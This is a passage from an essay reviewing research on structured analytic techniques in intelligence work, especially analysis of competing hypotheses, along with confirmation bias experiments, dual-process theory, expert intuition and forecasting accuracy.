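Researchers later looked for the bias in 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Each participant received tables with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The researchers chose the numbers so that participants' choices would show how they had combined the marks. Forty-one people balanced both kinds of evidence, 12 used only supporting evidence, and nine used only opposing evidence, as ACH prescribes. Nearly all of those who balanced the evidence changed their answer when its credibility changed,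 as they should have. Only a third of those who used only opposing evidence did so, but that figure is very rough because the group had just nine people.

These analysts had no earlier theory to defend, because they saw all the evidence at once with the marks already filled in. In the Iowa experiment, people had time to form a theory before the contrary evidence arrived, and even experienced analysts showed some bias. Intelligence work is often more like the Iowa experiment, so the Dutch results don't show that analysts are free of confirmation bias on the job.

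The same researchers gave similar tasks to 161 students and staff at a British university and varied only the layout. In one task, people who counted only the supporting evidence would pick the first hypothesis, while those who used the opposing evidence would pick the second. Most people who saw the hypotheses in columns, as in ACH and the handbook's Fantasia table, picked the first, as did most who read the evidence as ordinary text. Most who saw the hypotheses in rows picked the second. The layout of the table may matter more than Heuer supposed, although this result comes from a single task and the participants had not been taught ACH.

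### Training without a matrix

Some attempts to reduce bias don't use the ACH table. Dhami and colleagues point to work by Carey Morewedge and others (2015), in which people played a video game that measured their confirmation bias, explained it with examples, and gave them practice and personal feedback. A single session reduced the bias for at least two months. This is more encouraging than Heuer's comparison of biases to optical illusions would suggest, perhaps because players saw their own mistakes rather than just hearing a lecture. The reduction in bias doesn't necessarily mean that the players would write better intelligence reports.

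Simple questions can help as well. In a 1984 experiment that Dhami and colleagues also describe, people became less inclined to dismiss unwelcome evidence when experimenters told them to imagine how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. Of these experiments, this one is probably the closest to testing the handbook's quick techniques, such as the assumptions check.

Another approach is to teach people to handle probabilities. Karvetski and Mandel report an earlier experiment in which intelligence analysts learned to draw "natural sampling trees", which replace percentages with counts of people. In the tribes problem, an analyst would imagine 1,000 inhabitants, of whom 300 are Conda and 450 Dengo. Starting the tree with these base rates makes them hard to forget. Of the inhabitants under 40, 270 are Conda, 405 Dengo, 5 Acanda and 20 Bango. That makes 700 people, so the chance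 that one of them is Conda is 270 in 700, or 39%.

Before the training, 53% of the analysts consistently chose the answer they had rated as more probable, and afterwards 83% did. They took the second test right after the first test and the training, and there was no untrained comparison group, so practice may account for some of the improvement. But a sampling tree is also a structured method, and the poor results for ACH are not evidence against it.

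The best evidence on accuracy comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Volunteers gave probabilities for real political events, and the organisers scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that training that took less than an hour, and included advice to start from base rates, made forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate than those of untrained volunteers. The gain appeared in each of four years. An agency could test ACH in the same way, by teaching it to a random half of the forecasters and comparing the accuracy of the two halves.

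## Whether the two-systems account explains the results

A poor result for ACH could mean that the method never made people think slowly, or that it did and the slow thinking didn't help. The experiments can't separate these explanations because the researchers compared people's probabilities, ratings and written working, which don't show how much deliberate thought went into an answer.

Psychologists can test whether a task depends on deliberation. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) describes experiments in which people solve problems against a tight deadline or while memorising something else, which leaves them little capacity to deliberate. In another design, people give their first answer under those conditions, then answer the same problem again with no time limit. If analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) works by making people deliberate, a distracting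 memory task should remove most of its benefit. Nobody seems to have tried this. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin came closest by collecting estimates before and after people used ACH, but a changed estimate doesn't show how someone was thinking while filling in the table.

Supporters of structured methods have instead taken the use of a form as evidence that analysts deliberated. In a review for the research organisation RAND, Artner and colleagues credit the methods with "significant debiasing capabilities", but two pages later they report little or no evidence that particular techniques reduce the errors they target. Heuer and Pherson claimed only that the techniques have "face validity", meaning that each addresses a known problem in human thinking and appears to work. According to Mandel and colleagues, agencies adopted most of the methods on that basis, believing they must be better than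 nothing.

The control groups are also a problem. Most of the British analysts who worked without ACH devised their own structure, so they were almost certainly deliberating. The result therefore can't show how System 2 compares with System 1.

### How careful thinking goes wrong

Suppose an experimenter asks one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, asks another the same question about $30,000, and then has everyone estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, expect the two groups' estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the starting figures. Estimating an average is a deliberate, System 2 task, but the high figure brings Mercedes and BMWs to mind and the low one brings Volkswagens, so people reason carefully from a biased sample. They also confidently deny that the starting figure affected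 them.

Something similar could happen when a team lists its hypotheses for ACH. An analyst who has just read a long report on the Jugland Liberation Front may think of three ways the Front could have carried out the Fantasia bombings and only one other suspect. The team can then mark every cell carefully without noticing the missing hypotheses. Kahneman and Klein also mention Jonathan Evans's view that System 2 itself tends to settle for a satisfactory answer without considering alternatives. That is one of the errors ACH should prevent, so getting people to think slowly would not be enough.

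People can also use deliberation to defend a first impression, for example by preparing answers to objections. Artner and colleagues cite research in which devil's advocacy did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the hypothesis they already preferred.

The same review describes two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. A plausible reason is that working out how an event could happen makes it easier to imagine, so it seems more likely. Heuer and Pherson reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, not to predict which one will occur. That is a fair defence of scenarios, but the experiments are still evidence against the idea that more deliberate thought generally produces better judgements.

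Deliberation is most clearly useful when people have a correct rule to apply. In 1969 Kahneman and Tversky asked experts in statistics, including two textbook authors, to choose sample sizes for realistic experiments. The experts chose badly because they relied on intuition and ignored rules they knew, so Kahneman and Tversky recommended calculation instead. Training in natural sampling trees may have helped analysts by giving them a correct rule. But when ACH's count of crosses is misleading, counting carefully leads analysts to the wrong suspect.

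### Correcting too far

Even a method that changes people's thinking in the intended direction can make it worse. Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, object that trainers treat each bias as something to reduce, when many biases have an opposite. A warning against overconfidence, for example, helps only people who are overconfident, and may push everyone else into underconfidence.

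Suppose two analysts take the same course and afterwards lower their forecasts by 15 percentage points. The first used to say 90% for events that happened 75% of the time, and now correctly says 75%. The second used to say 75% for events that happened 90% of the time and now says 60%, so the error has grown from 15 points to 30.

Some analysts are too cautious. Mandel and Barnes (2014) found underconfidence in real strategic intelligence forecasts, and moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100% made them match events better. The participants in the graffiti experiment were also far too cautious by their own figures. Warnings about confirmation bias can encourage too much caution as well, because an analyst who keeps doubting a well-supported conclusion may never accept it. An agency therefore needs to know which way its analysts tend to err before choosing a correction, and a general instruction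 to slow down doesn't provide that information.

### What psychologists still defend

Dual-process theory remains among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology (Güss and Powell, 2026), but it has had critics for years. Evans and Stanovich open their 2013 defence of it by quoting several of them, including one who argued that the evidence fits a single system just as well. Their version of the theory is more modest than the popular one. They write of Type 1 and Type 2 processing instead of two systems, partly because "System 1" covers many different processes. They define Type 2 processing by its use of working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. Type 2 processing is often slower than Type 1, but they don't treat speed as a defining feature, and they reject the idea that Type 1 is always biased and Type 2 always correct.

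This version fits Heuer's argument about the limits of memory better than the popular version does. Storing some of the information in a table could free working memory for Type 2 thinking, whether the analyst works quickly or slowly.

Other psychologists want to drop the division altogether. Theorists have described Type 1 processing as efficient, unintentional, uncontrollable and unconscious. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts Melnikoff and Bargh's 2018 objection that these features need not occur together. A skilled typist presses the keys with little effort but still does so intentionally. An analyst filling in a hundredth ACH table may likewise act consciously and on purpose while hardly thinking, so calling the method "System 2" doesn't establish how much thought goes into it.

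Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, replied to Melnikoff and Bargh in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018) that they did not believe the features strictly align either. The two sides still disagree about whether the distinction is useful, but neither defends the simple version taught in some training, in which fast thinking causes the errors and slow thinking removes them.

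De Neys challenges another part of that version, the assumption that people usually solve a tricky problem by correcting a wrong first impression. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Kahneman and Klein report that about half of students at the most selective American universities get it wrong, and up to 90% at less selective ones. When experimenters collect a rushed answer and then a considered one, people who finish with the right answer to such puzzles often gave it the first time, so the high error rates are a weaker argument for slowing down than they seem.

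De Neys also cites a large set of experiments by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) on classic reasoning problems, in which limiting people's ability to deliberate reduced their accuracy from 62% to 52%. Deliberation helped, but much less than one would expect if correct answers depended on System 2. These problems use arithmetic and logic that educated adults have practised since school. Few analysts have had similar practice at judging who will win a civil war, so their first answers to such questions may be much worse.

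De Neys's account of what starts deliberation is more helpful to supporters of structured methods. People deliberate when no answer comes to mind or when feedback contradicts what they expected, such as when they assume a new colleague called Sue is a woman and then learn that Sue is a man. Without such a prompt, they need some internal signal that their first answer may be wrong. Older theories explain this signal badly, because if System 2 has to detect a conflict between the fast answer and the deliberate one, it must already have deliberated.

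A scheduled assumptions check avoids this difficulty because analysts carry it out whether or not anything seems wrong. Scheduling such checks is probably the best use red teams can make of the two-systems account. The account explains why people might need an outside prompt to reconsider, but not why their second answer should be better.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition served them well. Research in Klein's tradition included nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.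 Other researchers then helped turn the findings into training for new nurses.

Kahneman and Klein agree that such intuition develops only when the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and people have enough practice and feedback to learn them. People can learn the wrong lesson from poor feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor often suspected that certain patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. The patients did fall ill, because his unwashed hands spread the disease. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence in an intuition is not a reliable sign that it is correct.

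Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and court judges among the professionals who perform poorly despite experience. But Shanteau lists photo interpreters, whom intelligence agencies also employ, among those with real expertise. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An analyst might be very good at recognising a missile launcher in a photograph and poor at predicting whether a government will use it.

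Babetski thinks that Kahneman and Klein would class most of the questions analysts face as unpredictable, and would find the feedback from policymakers and events too poor for analysts to learn from efficiently. He still worries that structured methods could drive out real expertise, and suggests that this concern is one reason some senior CIA analysts are ambivalent about them. These views are compatible if expertise is as uneven as Kahneman and Klein believe. An agency could ask photo interpreters for quick opinions and require more explanation from forecasters. No one knows how often a structured method has overridden a sound hunch.

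An unpredictable environment also limits what System 2 can do, because deliberate thinking can't recover information that isn't there. Tetlock found that highly educated political experts made long-term forecasts no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task was impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. Some political questions are easier, since brief training improved accuracy in the later forecasting tournaments.

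The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) suggests a different way structure could help. Experts do better than novices when a task has well-organised cues, but no better when the cues are ambiguous, as they often are in intelligence. A method that organised the evidence well might let experts use knowledge they already had, including their intuition.

### Help from colleagues

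Heuer's claim that structured methods enable collaboration doesn't depend on the two-systems account. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* quotes Jack Davis, who valued structured analysis as insurance against judgements that rested only on private critical thinking, unstructured debate among colleagues and "subjective boss review". The last two are problems with how people work together, and a group could have both even if every member thought deliberately.

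The handbook's rule that senior people speak last is a simple example. A junior officer with a hunch that the general is wrong may keep quiet once the general has spoken. If the junior officer speaks first, the group hears the hunch, even though nobody has thought longer about the problem. A table can also bring out disagreement. Two colleagues who both blame group A for a bombing may find that they marked the detonator differently, and discuss it before either has written a draft.

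Averaging the British analysts' estimates improved them without requiring further thought from the analysts. The gain was partly arithmetic, but it is some indirect evidence that combining several people's views helps. It doesn't show that meeting rules work, and researchers have rarely tested structured methods in groups.

Advocates also told RAND that using structured methods early can save time later, when colleagues edit and agree on a report. Many analysts had complained that the methods took too long. An agency could settle the disagreement by recording the hours spent on each report, but the RAND review gives no such figures.

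What it does provide is a rare look at finished intelligence. Artner and colleagues examined 63 products, of which 18 showed signs of a structured method:

| Products | Reviewed | Used a structured method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency and CIA documents, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

The products written with structured methods covered a wider range of outcomes and generally distinguished assumptions from judgements more clearly. Those written without them tended to be based on the assumption that current trends would continue. One National Intelligence Council memo depended on an assumption that RAND's reviewers thought was open to challenge, and they believed an explicit assumptions check would have improved the memo.

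The range of outcomes was wider partly because ten of the 18 products used alternative scenarios, and a paper with several scenarios will discuss several outcomes. Analysts may also have chosen structured methods for topics where more than one outcome seemed possible. The reviewers did not examine accuracy, and they describe their work as a pilot study whose results may not apply to intelligence products in general. None of the 18 products is described as using ACH, so the review and the experiments are mostly about different methods.

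The review gives only partial support to the idea that structure makes reasoning visible. Most of the 2013 scenario papers did not explain how the scenarios were developed. One CIA paper set out two competing views of a country's political future but did not say whether analysts really disagreed or had taken sides for the exercise.

*Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* defends structured methods mainly for their transparency. Gustafson, who has advised the UK Cabinet Office and helped develop British military intelligence doctrine, argues that critics who ask whether the methods improve accuracy misunderstand their main purpose. A commander who can see the evidence, assumptions and rejected alternatives can decide how far to rely on an assessment. Colleagues can also return to it later and learn from its mistakes.

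This is a better argument than the claim that a form switches on System 2, but accuracy still needs to be tested, because Gustafson also writes that the methods reduce "the risk of catastrophic misjudgement". He suggests that structured analysis may have helped American and British analysts foresee Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when France and Germany did not. The comparison is weak evidence because the countries may have differed in many other ways. Gustafson also cites his own 2025 research, which found that structured reasoning and communication made British intelligence products more reliable and easier to act on, but the article gives no figures.

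A visible record is useful only if it shows what led to the conclusion. Some of the British analysts who used ACH reached conclusions that didn't match their own working, so a commander reading one of their tables would have seen reasoning that the analyst had not followed. A colleague might have caught the mismatch, which is a good reason to have someone else read the table, but the experiment didn't include a second reader.

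Gustafson is more persuasive about learning from past assessments. Good feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, so the records that structured methods leave could eventually improve an analyst's fast judgements. But those records would have to include forecasts that someone can score. An analyst who gives an invasion a 70% chance can check, over many such forecasts, whether about 70% come true, but would learn much less from only ranking invasion as more likely than a bluff. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue for aligning forecasting more closely with structured methods, which could help to add scorable forecasts to the records.

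An experiment could separate the value of filling in a table from the value of showing it to others. Some analysts would complete a table and put it away before writing their judgement, while others would give it to a colleague who could question it. If most of the benefit comes from slow thinking, both groups should do better than analysts who had no table. If it comes mainly from colleagues' questions, most of the improvement should appear in the group that shared its tables.
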